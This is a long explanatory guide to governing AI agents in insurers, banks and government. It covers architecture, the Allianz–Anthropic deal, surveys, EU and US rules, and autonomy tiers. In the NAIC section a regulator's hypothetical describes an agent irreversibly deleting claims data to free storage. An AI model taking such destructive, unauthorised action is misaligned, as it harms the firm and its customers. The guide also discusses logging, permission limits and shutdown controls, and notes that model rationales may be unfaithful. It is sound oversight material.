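# Deploying AI agents in insurers, other regulated firms and government: access limits, logging, human oversight and assurance

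## What AI agents do in an insurer and why their actions need evidence

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through software tools. A chatbot can explain what a home policy covers and leave a person to decide what to do next, but an agent built on the same language model can look up the policy, read the plumber's invoice, work out what the insurer owes and send the money. Insurers, banks and public bodies now give agents this kind of work, along with a good deal of programming, and must be able to show afterwards what each agent did and on whose authority.

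In a hypothetical example, an insurer uses an AI agent to handle 2,000 small property claims a day. Customers upload photographs and invoices for burst pipes or broken windows. The agent reads them, checks the policy and either proposes a payment to a claims handler or makes the payment itself, depending on how much freedom the insurer has given it. At an average payment of €500, the agent handles about €1 million of claims a day.

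### Model, harness and tools

An agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text (and usually images) and produces text. The model cannot open a file or move money on its own. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, permissions and memory and records what it does. A tool is an ordinary program that does a task such as fetching a policy, reading a document or creating a payment. The harness gives the model a list of these tools, with a description of each and the inputs it needs. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format, and the harness runs the program and returns the result as text. A tool call is one such request, with its arguments and its result.

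Suppose a customer claims €430 for a burst pipe. The harness passes the model its instructions and the claim form. The model requests the uploaded documents and gets back the text of a plumber's invoice. It then requests the customer's policy from the system of record, the database the firm treats as authoritative. The policy was in force when the pipe burst, covers water damage and has an excess (the part of a loss the customer pays) of €100. The model subtracts the excess from the claim and requests a payment of €330. The harness checks the request against the agent's permissions, then sends it to the payment system, holds it for a handler's approval or refuses it. The harness returns the result to the model, which drafts a letter to the customer and stops.

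An agent chooses each step as it works, based on what it has just read. It might write to the customer if an invoice is blurred, or check another database if the policy lists a second address. Older claims automation follows a script, which an engineer can read to find out what happened to a claim. Firms buy agents for their flexibility, but that flexibility means a firm cannot reconstruct how a claim was handled from the program alone and needs a record of each run.

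Agents reach business systems through connectors, which translate the model's requests into a form the claims or payment system accepts. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, published in 2024. Under MCP, a small server program in front of the claims system lists the available tools and the inputs each one takes, and any harness that supports the protocol can find and call them. The firm therefore doesn't have to build a separate connection for every pairing of agent and system. Whether the agent can pay out €5,000 depends on the account it logs in with and on the checks that the harness and the payment system apply, not on MCP. A €1,000 limit enforced by the payment system is stronger protection than the same limit written in the model's instructions, because the model may fail to follow them.

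### Agents that write code and agents that handle claims

The small-claims agent is a business-process agent, which means it carries out steps of a business process in the firm's systems. A coding agent reads, writes and runs code and edits files. A developer at the same insurer might ask one to find out why the claims system deducts the excess twice when it pays a claim in two instalments. The agent searches the code, writes a test that reproduces the fault, changes the calculation, runs the other tests to check that nothing else broke, and submits the change for a colleague to review.

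If a claims agent makes a wrong payment, it affects one household immediately, whereas a coding agent's mistake affects nobody until the insurer releases the code, and then it may affect every claim that passes through the system. The insurer can run the code as often as it likes before release, but it cannot rehearse a real payment to a customer. Much of the evidence about a coding agent therefore comes from testing and reviewing its changes, while for a claims agent the insurer needs a usable record of every case.

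The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that software engineering was the most mature application of AI among the financial firms it surveyed, with 42% reporting full deployment. That figure includes all AI help with code, even simple autocompletion.

### The Allianz–Anthropic partnership

On 9 January 2026 the German insurer Allianz, which has around 97 million customers, announced a global partnership with Anthropic that covers both sorts of agent. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic strikes enterprise AI deal with Allianz* (2026). Allianz set out three projects in its announcement.

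In the first, Allianz adds Anthropic's Claude models to its internal AI platform, which all staff may use, and MCP connectors are to link data held in different applications. Allianz's developers also get Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which thousands of them were already using at the time of the announcement.

In the second project, the two companies are building agents that carry a claim through several steps, from document intake to processing, in lines such as motor and health insurance. Under what Allianz calls its human-in-the-loop principle, employees take over, especially in sensitive or very complex cases. The announcement doesn't define "sensitive" or state whether the agent, a fixed rule or an employee decides that a case qualifies, which matters a great deal for a health insurer.

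The third project bears most directly on evidence. Allianz and Anthropic are developing systems to "log every decision, rationale, and data source", with the aim of making every AI-driven action traceable. The software that runs the agent can record decisions and data sources from outside the model, such as which payment the agent requested and which records it opened. A rationale, however, is text that the model writes about its own choice, and it may leave out the factors that decided it.

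Allianz described only the coding agent as already in wide use, and it gave the number of users but no measure of faults avoided or time saved. The claims agents and the logging systems were still under development. In the announcement, Allianz also listed claims automation that was already live, for spoiled food in Australia and pet insurance invoices in Germany, but didn't connect either one to Claude.

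Later reports add little. In *AI at Work*, a page updated on 27 March 2026, Allianz wrote that it was rolling out Claude for Enterprise to employees across the group who request it, and that staff had created more than 30,000 agents in an internal laboratory. The laboratory is for experiments, so the number shows interest but reveals little about how many agents work on real claims. Allianz did not mention the motor and health agents or the logging systems on that page. In July its assistance and travel insurance subsidiary, Allianz Partners, announced that it would cut 1,500 to 1,800 of its more than 22,000 jobs and gave AI as a reason, according to Claims Journal's *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs* (2026). The report does not link the cuts to Anthropic. Still, an insurer that promises employees will take over the hard cases needs enough experienced employees to do so, and any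 insurer that automates and cuts staff at the same time risks having too few.

The partnership is good evidence that a very large insurer wants traceable agents and has given many developers a coding agent. It does not yet show that an agent can settle motor or health claims safely, or that the promised kind of log works.

### How far other insurers have gone

Zurich is another large insurer publicly named as using AI agents, but the claim that its deployment succeeded comes from the supplier. Richard Hartley, who runs the software firm Cytora, says the firm's deployment with Zurich proves that the technology has moved past the experimental stage (O'Hanlon, 2026, *Cytora CEO says Zurich proves agentic AI is beyond pilots*).

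Other suppliers give figures without naming the insurers, as in *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026), a Claims Journal round-up of new products. Shift Technology, a Paris firm, said early adopters reported 30% faster claims handling, a 60% overall automation rate and accuracy above 99% in assessing claims. Cozmo AI, a San Francisco company, said an early deployment cut the time to estimate property damage from a day or two to under ten minutes. CLARA Analytics assigns a team of agents to each complex injury claim and leaves the decisions to human adjusters. The sellers chose which results to report. The results may well be real, but "accuracy" could mean agreement with a human handler, agreement with a later audit or a looser standard. Even 99% accuracy would leave the imaginary insurer with 20 wrong assessments a day.

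Surveys give a broader picture, though they count different things. The newest is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article relaying the Financial Times' account of the findings, reports that 80% of responding firms had deployed AI agents and only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, and they reported on themselves.

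The best source on insurers is a survey of 347 of them in 25 countries by EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor. EIOPA (2026) reported that nearly two-thirds used generative AI, mostly at the proof-of-concept stage. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), a law firm's summary, counts 84 agentic uses among the 957 that insurers described, or about 9%, and most of the 84 were in early development. Those already in production included chatbots that give information about claims and systems that summarise customers' calls. EIOPA (2025) had asked for responses by 15 July 2025, so the data are some seventeen months old, which is a long time in this field.

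The 80% and 9% figures differ partly because they count different things. The British survey counts firms, so a bank with one agent among fifty AI tools counts in full, while the European figure counts tools. The figures also date from different times, and definitions of "agentic" vary. Forrester's *Agentic AI In Insurance*, an analyst firm's commentary, criticises the use of the term for everything from summarising assistants to fully autonomous systems. CCAF's Cambridge survey falls between the two figures. It found that 52% of 352 financial firms were adopting agentic AI between October 2025 and January 2026, including 29 percentage points in pilots. The share among traditional institutions was 45%. Participation was voluntary, so keen firms were probably more likely to respond.

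Executives also may not know their own firms well. In a BlackRock survey of 463 insurance executives, top management and the level below differed by 22 points on how far AI had come, with top management seeing more progress, according to Insurance Business' *Insurance C-suites see far more AI progress than senior managers do* (2026). The sector as a whole does not yet seem to be moving from pilots to wide deployment, although the trade publication CIO Dive took the Allianz deal as part of such a shift. Rodriguez (2026), in *Most P&C insurers remain stuck in the AI pilot stage*, reported a study by the consultancy Capgemini, based on interviews with 344 senior executives in 18 markets, in which around 60% of property and casualty insurers were still exploring AI or testing concepts. In the same study, 42% of insurers used no performance indicators to tell whether their AI investments worked.

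The sources agree much more about agents' autonomy than about their adoption. Forrester judges that most agents in live use at insurers support human decisions rather than replace them. In *Generative AI EU Market Survey*, the lawyers Mitton and Smith (2026) interpret the European results the same way and call it "a very bold choice" to use agents outside closely controlled situations. An insurer that lets its agent pay claims unaided is therefore giving it more autonomy than most of its peers do, and will have to produce its own evidence because it can learn little from their experience.

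### Who answers for the agent, and who checks it

The customer with the burst pipe may ask why she received €330. A supervisor may ask whether customers with similar losses were treated similarly, and a court may ask three years later which version of the policy the insurer relied on. The insurer owes each of them an answer, whether a handler, a script or an agent made the decision. Jessica Rusu, chief data officer of Britain's FCA, said in an interview carried in The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) that the FCA will apply existing rules to agents. These include the senior managers regime, which makes named executives personally answerable for their part of the business, and the consumer duty, which requires firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers.

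Many firms seem to expect less responsibility for AI than regulators would give them. When CCAF asked who should be accountable for AI, 38% of regulators put primary responsibility on the regulated firm, which was their most common answer. Only 18% of firms and 16% of suppliers agreed, and both groups preferred to decide case by case. An insurer that hopes to share the blame with its supplier should plan for its supervisor to disagree.

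It should also ask what it could show that supervisor today. According to 凤凰网's account of the British survey, third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of these systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. A supplier can vouch for how its product behaves in general, but it usually can't explain what happened to a particular claim, because that depends on the insurer's documents, its policy data and the permissions it set.

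The insurer also can't rely on asking the agent afterwards. A claims handler may remember why an invoice looked odd, but a model retains nothing of a run that the harness didn't store. If someone questions the run a month later, the model can produce a plausible explanation with no connection to what happened. If the small-claims agent misreads one common invoice layout and gets 1% of claims wrong, that comes to 20 claims a day and 5,000 over 250 working days. A good record lets the insurer search for the layout, find the affected customers and correct the errors, rather than knowing only that some of its half a million decisions were wrong.

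Three groups inside the firm need that record. The business owner, here the head of claims, is the manager who decides what the agent is for and answers for the process and its results. Risk and compliance staff set limits on the agent and check its conduct against the law and the firm's own rules, and they shouldn't share the head of claims' targets for speed. Internal audit examines the work of the other two and reports to the board. Titles vary between firms, but supervisors expect somebody to hold each duty. In guidance summarised by the consultancy iason (2025), EIOPA asks insurers to define the responsibilities of their governing bodies and of functions such as compliance and data protection. Unclear responsibility was also one reason that AI projects never got past the proof of concept, according to interviews with more than 40 US insurance executives by the services firm ReSource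 Pro, cited by Rodriguez.

The three groups use the same evidence to answer different questions. The head of claims wants to know how many claims the agent settled yesterday and how many customers complained. A compliance officer wants to see every case in which the agent turned a customer down and no person looked at the file. An auditor might start from the bank statement, pick fifty payments and ask for the agent's record of each. If three have no record, the auditor has found a fault that the head of claims could not have seen on a daily dashboard, because the dashboard draws on those same records.

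## Working out which rules apply to an agent

Most of the laws that govern an insurer's agent apply to decisions, such as refusing a claim or setting a premium, regardless of who or what makes them, and few mention agents. Before it builds anything, a firm can work out which laws apply by writing down the decision the agent will affect, the people that decision affects, the jurisdiction, and whether the firm is the provider or the deployer of the system.

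The firm has to identify each decision an agent makes, because different rules may govern each one. "Handles small claims" is too vague, since the agent in the burst-pipe example decides whether the policy covers a loss, how much the insurer owes and perhaps whether the claim looks fraudulent. A customer-service agent that only explains policies makes no decisions, but that changes if somebody gives it a tool that quotes health premiums. The firm therefore has to review the agent's decisions again whenever it gets a new tool, even if the model stays the same.

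Private individuals have more protection than companies. If the broken window belongs to a bakery that trades as a company, the EU's rules on automated decisions about individuals don't apply, although insurance law still does. An insurer that thinks only about its customers could easily miss that its own staff count as affected people too. An agent that assigns claims to handlers based on their past behaviour, or scores their performance, falls under the employment heading of the EU's AI Act.

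Which jurisdiction's rules apply depends mostly on where the insurer operates and where its customers are, and hardly at all on where the model runs. The AI Act also applies to a firm outside the EU when someone uses its system's output inside the EU. In the United States, insurance law is mainly state law, so fifty regulators may oversee an insurer's use of a single agent.

Under the AI Act, the provider of an AI system develops it, or has someone else develop it, and markets it or puts it to use under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. An insurer that buys a finished underwriting product is normally a deployer. An insurer that builds an agent by combining a general-purpose model with its own instructions and connectors is both the provider and the deployer of that agent, even if only its own staff use it. The company that supplies the model is responsible only for the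 model.

A firm can also become a provider by accident. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or puts a general tool to a high-risk use. An employee could quickly make their employer a provider by setting up the office AI assistant to score applicants for life insurance. At Allianz, where staff have built 30,000 or more agents, it must be hard to know what each one is for.

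### What the AI Act treats as high-risk in insurance

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. For insurers, point 5(c) covers AI systems intended for risk assessment and pricing in relation to natural persons in life and health insurance. Point 5(b), on creditworthiness, is the counterpart for banks.

Motor, home, travel and commercial insurance therefore fall outside point 5(c). On the point's plain wording, claims handling also falls outside it in every line of insurance, because an insurer that settles a claim is neither assessing a risk nor setting a price. As a result, an agent that adds €4 a month to a health premium is high-risk, but an agent that refuses to pay for an operation under the same policy is not, even though the customer who needs the operation has much more at stake. That customer has to rely on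 other law.

The scope of point 5(c) is disputed. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) devote a section to it, and Lehtmets (2026) says the products the draft addresses include long-term care, personal pensions, credit life, motor and home insurance. PensionsEurope (2026), a trade body, wants personal pensions removed from paragraph 317 of the draft because the Act never mentions them. That is a fair objection to guidance that extends a closed list, though pricing a pension that pays out for life does involve estimating how long somebody will live.

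One detail in the draft matters because agents tend to combine several functions. The Act exempts fraud detection from the credit-scoring category. According to the law firm William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, life and health insurance have no such exemption, so a pricing agent that also looks for fraud stays high-risk unless the fraud function is a separate system with its own purpose.

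Insurers have argued most about generalised linear models (GLMs), statistical formulas that combine the effects of factors such as age and smoking into an expected cost. Actuaries have used them for decades. EIOPA's chair wrote to the EU institutions in the spring to ask for clarification, according to the Actuarial Association of Europe (2026), which supports the request. EIOPA followed up in July with its *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026). (GAMs, or generalised additive models, are a more flexible relative of GLMs.) The Association also wants the Commission to classify systems by their autonomy and the human oversight over them rather than by line of business (*Consultation Summary EC Guidelines on Classifying High Risk AI Systems*, 2026).

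None of this would do much to exempt an agent from the rules. A language model that reads a doctor's report and passes its findings to a GLM is not a GLM, so excluding GLMs would not exclude the agent. A test based on autonomy would be more likely to cover agents than any other kind of system.

Article 6(3) exempts systems on the list that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. An agent that sorts medical reports by date might qualify. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their health. This rules out most useful underwriting agents. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system.

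### The duties that follow, and when they start

An insurer that builds an agent to assess applicants for life cover is its provider. It must design the agent to record events automatically throughout its lifetime (Article 12) and must keep the logs under its control for at least six months (Article 19), though other laws often require longer. Under Article 14, it must also build the agent so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, notice their own tendency to over-trust it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The insurer also needs technical documentation and a conformity assessment, but for insurance it carries out that assessment itself, so nobody outside the firm has to examine the agent before launch.

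As deployer, the insurer must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the agent, and keep the logs under the insurer's control (Article 26). It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. Among private firms, this duty applies mainly to deployers in the credit and life and health insurance categories and to those that provide public services. The insurer must describe how and how often it will use the agent, which groups the agent may harm and how, who will oversee it, and what the insurer will do if the harm occurs. Under Article 86, a rejected applicant can also demand a meaningful explanation of the agent's role in the decision. Breaching most of these duties carries a maximum fine of €15 million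 or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reported. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026. Systems that generate text must also mark their output in a machine-readable way, and the grace period for those already on the market ended on 2 December 2026. The Omnibus also softened the rule on staff training, so firms must take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

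Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes a transitional rule. A high-risk system on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the new requirements only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. An insurer might therefore launch its underwriting agent in November 2027 to try to avoid the requirements permanently.

That would be a fragile plan, because agents rarely stay as they were at launch. Suppliers withdraw old models, and the firm adds tools and widens permissions. Risk can also change a great deal when the model stays the same. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit-rating agency for insurers, gave US regulators an example, recorded in the minutes of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners' *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). When the UK's AI Security Institute let models process 100 million tokens (small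 pieces of text) instead of 10 million in simulated cyberattacks, their performance rose by 59% without retraining. Lawyers could dispute whether a larger token budget is a "substantial modification". To rely on the transitional rule, an insurer would have to freeze its agent, and would then be using an ageing system for some of its most sensitive decisions.

### EU rules that already apply to claims agents

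The small-claims agent is not high-risk under the AI Act, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to the kind of decisions it makes since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a claim very probably qualifies, since it denies someone money under a contract. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Where the firm relies on the contract or on consent, the customer can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. The conditions are tighter for decisions based on health data, which require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

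In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for insurers to argue, as many would, that their agent only proposes and a handler decides. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that banks used to decide on loans. It argued that only the banks made decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would not have had to explain the score to the customer, and the bank could not have done so.

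The case involved two firms, and a court might take a different view when the score and the handler are inside the same insurer. A handler who reads the file and sometimes disagrees makes the decision. But if handlers approve 400 proposals a day and change almost none, the insurer will struggle to argue that the agent's proposal was just one input. The agent's legal status then depends on how handlers actually behave, whatever the insurer's policy documents say.

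In Germany, section 37 of the Federal Data Protection Act helps the small-claims insurer by lifting the Article 22 ban for decisions under an insurance contract that grant the customer's request. An agent may therefore pay the full €330 by itself, but a refusal or reduction needs another legal basis or a person. This division is sensible even where no statute provides it, because a customer who gets everything they asked for has little to contest. It does not prevent overpayment, which is the insurer's own problem. Firms should check the current text of Article 22, since the Commission proposed rewording it in November 2025.

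The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and all but the smallest insurers since January 2025. It governs a financial firm's information technology, including suppliers' services, so it covers the harness, the connectors and a model hosted by a supplier. The insurer must list its technology contracts in a register. If a service supports a critical or important function, as a claims-payment agent might, the contract must give the insurer rights of access and audit, and the insurer needs a plan for leaving the supplier. However, Imsirovic told the US regulators that the right to test a vendor's system and to be notified of important updates can be much harder to obtain than controls inside the firm. DORA also requires firms to report major technology incidents, whether or not an agent caused them.

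EIOPA's *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025) explains how national supervisors should apply existing insurance law to AI systems that the AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk, such as a motor claims agent. It expects insurers to assess the risk of each system first, then choose proportionate measures on fairness, data, record-keeping, explanation, human oversight and security. The opinion creates no new obligations, so a supervisor who objects to an agent has to enforce the underlying law. But insurers can get a good idea from the opinion of what the supervisor will ask to see.

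### What American insurance regulators ask for

In December 2023 the NAIC, through which US state insurance regulators coordinate, adopted a Model Bulletin on insurers' use of AI. Each state can issue it in its own name, and roughly half had done so by 2025. The bulletin applies existing laws, chiefly those against unfair trade practices and unfair claims settlement. Regulators expect an insurer to have a written programme for governing its AI, including AI from outside suppliers, and to produce the documents when an examiner asks.

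The bulletin did not give examiners a standard set of questions. The NAIC has been drafting one, first called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and now the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*, the working group changed the name to reduce confusion about the document's purpose, and the supplement is not a certification, a rating or a new law. Twelve states have piloted it since March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Some used it in examinations they had already planned, and others used it as a separate questionnaire.

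Version 5.0, which the NAIC (2026) prepared for public comment in September, has four exhibits. They start with a count of the insurer's AI systems and end with the data behind individual models.

- In Exhibit A, the insurer counts its AI systems in each area of the business and the models with a direct impact on consumers or a material financial impact, with a separate column for generative and agentic AI. Regulators also request a full inventory of models.
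- Exhibit B covers the governance programme, in a narrative or a checklist form. The insurer explains who maintains the programme, what the board sees, and whether the people who validate a system are independent of those who developed it.
- Exhibit C goes into individual high-risk models: version, supplier, limitations, last test date, and whether the model automates a decision, suggests one or merely supplies information.
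- Exhibit D lists 24 named types of data, from aerial images to voice analysis, and the insurer states where each comes from and how the model uses it.

Two definitions prevent an insurer from using human review to keep its agent out of scrutiny. The draft counts a model as having direct consumer impact if it automates a human decision or "augments" one, so the small-claims agent stays on the list even if a handler approves its decisions. The regulators also want to see inherent risk, meaning the risk before any controls, so an insurer can't call a payment agent low-risk on the ground that somebody checks the payments.

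One question in Exhibit B fits agents especially well because it requires the insurer to explain how it assesses a system's autonomy and reversibility. At the August meeting, Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, illustrated why reversibility matters. If a chatbot misinforms a customer, an employee can correct the error, but an insurer may never recover from an agent that irreversibly deletes its claims data to free up storage.

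In other respects, the exhibits suit pricing models better than agents. Regulators do not ask directly in any of them for a list of an agent's permissions, a record of its actions or a means of stopping it. Imsirovic's presentation was more relevant to agents. In his view, an insurer with agents should be able to show that it has tested their permissions, that it can reconstruct their actions from logs, that it can shut a process down and return it to a safe state, and that someone has the authority to override them. AM Best stressed that these were points for discussion, not rating criteria. Even an insurer preparing only for the exhibits would do well to have that evidence ready.

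### The insurers' objections and the regulators' replies

The industry disliked the project from the start. Several trade groups complained in a joint letter that the pilot lacked detail and guidance, according to JD Supra's *NAIC Fall Meeting Lineup*. Hilton, in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, reported that trade groups heavily criticized it at the December 2025 meeting but regulators were determined to go ahead. At that meeting, the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), whose members hold 93% of the life industry's assets, suggested leaving out algorithms that don't make autonomous decisions, according to the minutes (NAIC, 2026). Version 5.0 still covers systems that only advise a person.

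ACLI made a longer list of requests in July 2026. It argued that the definition of an AI system was broad enough to include fixed formulas, and that regulators should exclude GLMs because they are well understood and other rules already cover them. It cited EIOPA's July analysis, which found that the risks of GLMs come mainly from governance and business practice. It also asked regulators to let insurers send one submission to several states, explicitly protect confidential answers, and delete Exhibit D, which it considered burdensome and of little regulatory value.

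In version 5.0 the regulators gave way on several practical points. They may accept an answer the insurer has already given another state, they explained how confidentiality works, and they allow an insurer to use its own materiality threshold if it discloses and explains it. They also dropped the rows on legal work and on services to brokers and agents, which ACLI had objected to. They conceded much less on scope. GLMs stayed in, with their own column and a warning that they too can discriminate unfairly, though an examiner may stop after Exhibit A if an insurer uses nothing more complicated than GLMs. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* presents the September revision as a widening of the pilot. Exhibit D also stayed, and examiners may tailor it to the line of business.

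ACLI's complaint about GLMs has some merit, because examiners who must read hundreds of entries on familiar formulas have less time for the few systems that can spend money. But EIOPA's finding also supports the regulators, because if the risk lies in how a firm governs a model rather than in its mathematics, examiners have good reason to check how simple models are governed too. The separate column for generative and agentic AI seems a reasonable compromise, since it lets examiners go straight to the systems that need attention.

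The NAIC aimed to adopt the final version at its fall meeting in Dallas, and its *2026 Fall National Meeting Tentative Agenda* (2026) lists the working group for 16 November. The timetable and agenda show only that a vote was planned. An insurer should check the latest version's status with its own state before relying on version 5.0. Adoption may matter less than it appears, because examiners can ask these questions under powers they already have. Mondaq's *What to Do If You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, written by lawyers, describes even the pilot as in effect an early examination that may influence which risks regulators pursue.

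### State laws and the gap in bank guidance

Individual states are moving ahead of the NAIC. Connecticut has proposed requiring insurers to keep testing their AI and to have mechanisms to halt unauthorised actions (Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, 4 December 2026). That would turn part of Imsirovic's list into a legal duty. California is still collecting evidence. Its insurance department has scheduled a public workshop for 15 December and wants insurers to answer a survey on their use of AI by 30 December (Insurance Journal, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*, 2026).

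The strictest laws concern health insurance. The EU's list of high-risk uses omits health insurance claims, but several US states restrict how AI can be used in them. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. AI may assist but may not make that decision. Texas went further in September 2025 and barred automated systems from making such a denial "wholly or partly". An agent that drafts refusals for a doctor to sign is therefore risky in Texas, even if the doctor reads every file. Arizona and Maryland have passed laws with the same general aim. Connecticut also has new rules on AI in its state employee health plans, which serve more than 270,000 people (Udoma, 2026, *CT regulates the use of AI in state health plans*). A health insurer that works across the US would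 probably find it simplest to let agents approve care but not refuse it.

For fifteen years, US bank supervisors relied on model-risk guidance from 2011, under which banks were expected to validate their models independently and keep an inventory of them. In April 2026 the federal banking agencies replaced it with guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is changing so fast. A bank's agents remain subject to the general duty to operate safely and soundly, to the guidance on outside suppliers and to consumer law, but the bank can't cite the model-risk guidance as a standard that its agents meet. Most banks will probably keep applying the old validation and inventory practices to agents because they have nothing better.

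### Singapore

Singapore has addressed agents more directly than the EU or the United States. In January 2026 its digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI. Under the framework, firms should limit in advance what an agent can reach and do, make named people accountable for it, apply technical controls throughout its life and tell users what they are responsible for. Singapore's financial supervisor, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025 that cover agents as well as older kinds of AI. Under the proposal, a financial firm would keep an inventory of its AI and rate each use by its potential impact, its complexity and how far the firm relies on it. An insurer with no business in Singapore could use the voluntary framework as a checklist because it covers tools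 and permissions, which the EU's AI Act barely mentions.

### Four agents worked through

The table applies the four questions to an insurer that builds each agent itself on a purchased model and sells to individuals in the EU and the United States. The insurer is therefore both provider and deployer in EU terms. DORA applies to all four agents.

| Agent | Decision it affects | Main EU rules | Main US rules |
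|---|---|---|---|
| Life underwriting agent | Whether a person gets cover and at what price | High-risk under point 5(c), with full duties from 2 December 2027; GDPR Article 22 now, with stricter conditions for health data | Model Bulletin; unfair discrimination law; likely to appear in Exhibits A, C and D |
| Motor claims agent | Whether the insurer pays for a loss, and how much | Not high-risk; GDPR Article 22 and EIOPA's opinion now | Unfair claims settlement law; Model Bulletin; Exhibit A even if a handler approves each payment |
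| Customer-service agent | None, if it only gives information | Duty to tell people it is an AI, since 2 August 2026; sales rules if it recommends a policy | Unfair trade practices law; disclosure laws in some states |
| Coding agent that edits pricing code | None directly, but its changes can alter every premium | Not high-risk itself; DORA's rules on software changes; the AI Act if the code belongs to a high-risk pricing system | Rate-filing law; Model Bulletin for the pricing system |

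The rules for the motor claims agent depend heavily on the details of its decisions. It handles little sensitive data when assessing a dented door. If it also reads hospital reports to value an injury, the GDPR's stricter conditions for health data apply, although the agent remains outside the high-risk list. An insurer could avoid much of this difficulty by sending every injury claim to a person.

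The coding agent is the easiest of the four to overlook, because it never deals with customers and an inventory of "AI that makes decisions" would leave it out. If it changes how a high-risk life pricing system rounds a smoker's age, the insurer must work out whether the edit is a substantial modification. DORA requires the insurer to record, test and approve the change in any case, and the detailed rules under it require whoever approves a change to be independent of whoever made it, so the agent can't approve its own work. In the United States, insurers in many lines of business must file their rates with the state and charge what they filed. A small coding error could put every new policy in breach, and a customer who paid too much couldn't tell that an agent was involved.

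## Choosing which tasks an agent may do and how freely

The law restricts some automated decisions, such as refusing a claim, but an insurer can decide most of what its agent may do alone. To settle one burst-pipe claim, an agent takes perhaps a dozen actions with very different risks. An agent that fetches the wrong policy can quickly fetch the right one, but the insurer may never recover €330 sent to the wrong bank account. The insurer therefore needs a rule for each action rather than a single decision to approve or reject the agent.

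### Listing and scoring the agent's actions

The insurer starts by registering each use of an agent, with its purpose, its owner and the systems the agent accesses. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* describes a process for registering every AI use early and tracking it until the company retires it. Allianz had more than 900 uses on its register in 2026. A firm whose staff build experimental agents, as Allianz's do, also needs a rule for when an experiment counts as a use. A sensible threshold is the first time the agent reads real customer data or writes to a system of record.

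Next, the insurer lists every action the agent can take. The tools in the harness are a good starting point, but one tool can perform several actions. A payment tool might send €50 to the account on file or €5,000 to an account added this morning, and these belong on separate lines. People easily forget actions that move no money, such as sending a letter, closing a claim or saving a note that the agent will read next time.

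The insurer then scores each action. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) recommends classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. It is joint advice from six cyber security agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Impact is how much harm one wrong action would do, and to whom. Likelihood is how often the agent gets the action wrong, including when somebody is trying to trick it. Reversibility depends on whether the insurer can undo the action and whether undoing it helps. For example, the insurer can withdraw a letter accusing a customer of fraud, but the customer will already have read it.

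The agencies don't prescribe a way to combine the three scores. Multiplying them can give a rare disaster the same score as a frequent nuisance. It is safer to let impact and reversibility set the level of human control, and to let a high error rate raise it. A low error rate shouldn't lower the control on an irreversible action, because the estimate comes from tests that may have missed the worst case.

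According to its *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Allianz sets human oversight more coarsely, for each AI system, after a privacy impact assessment and an AI risk assessment. A single level of oversight suits a system that does one thing, but a claims agent needs several. Otherwise, a person will have to approve all its harmless actions because the most dangerous one requires approval.

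### Three tiers of autonomy

An autonomy tier is a class of actions that share one rule on human approval or review. Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026), in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, propose three tiers for agents that help security teams in financial firms:

- In Tier 1, the agent acts autonomously. This covers reversible work such as looking up information, sorting alerts and writing summaries.
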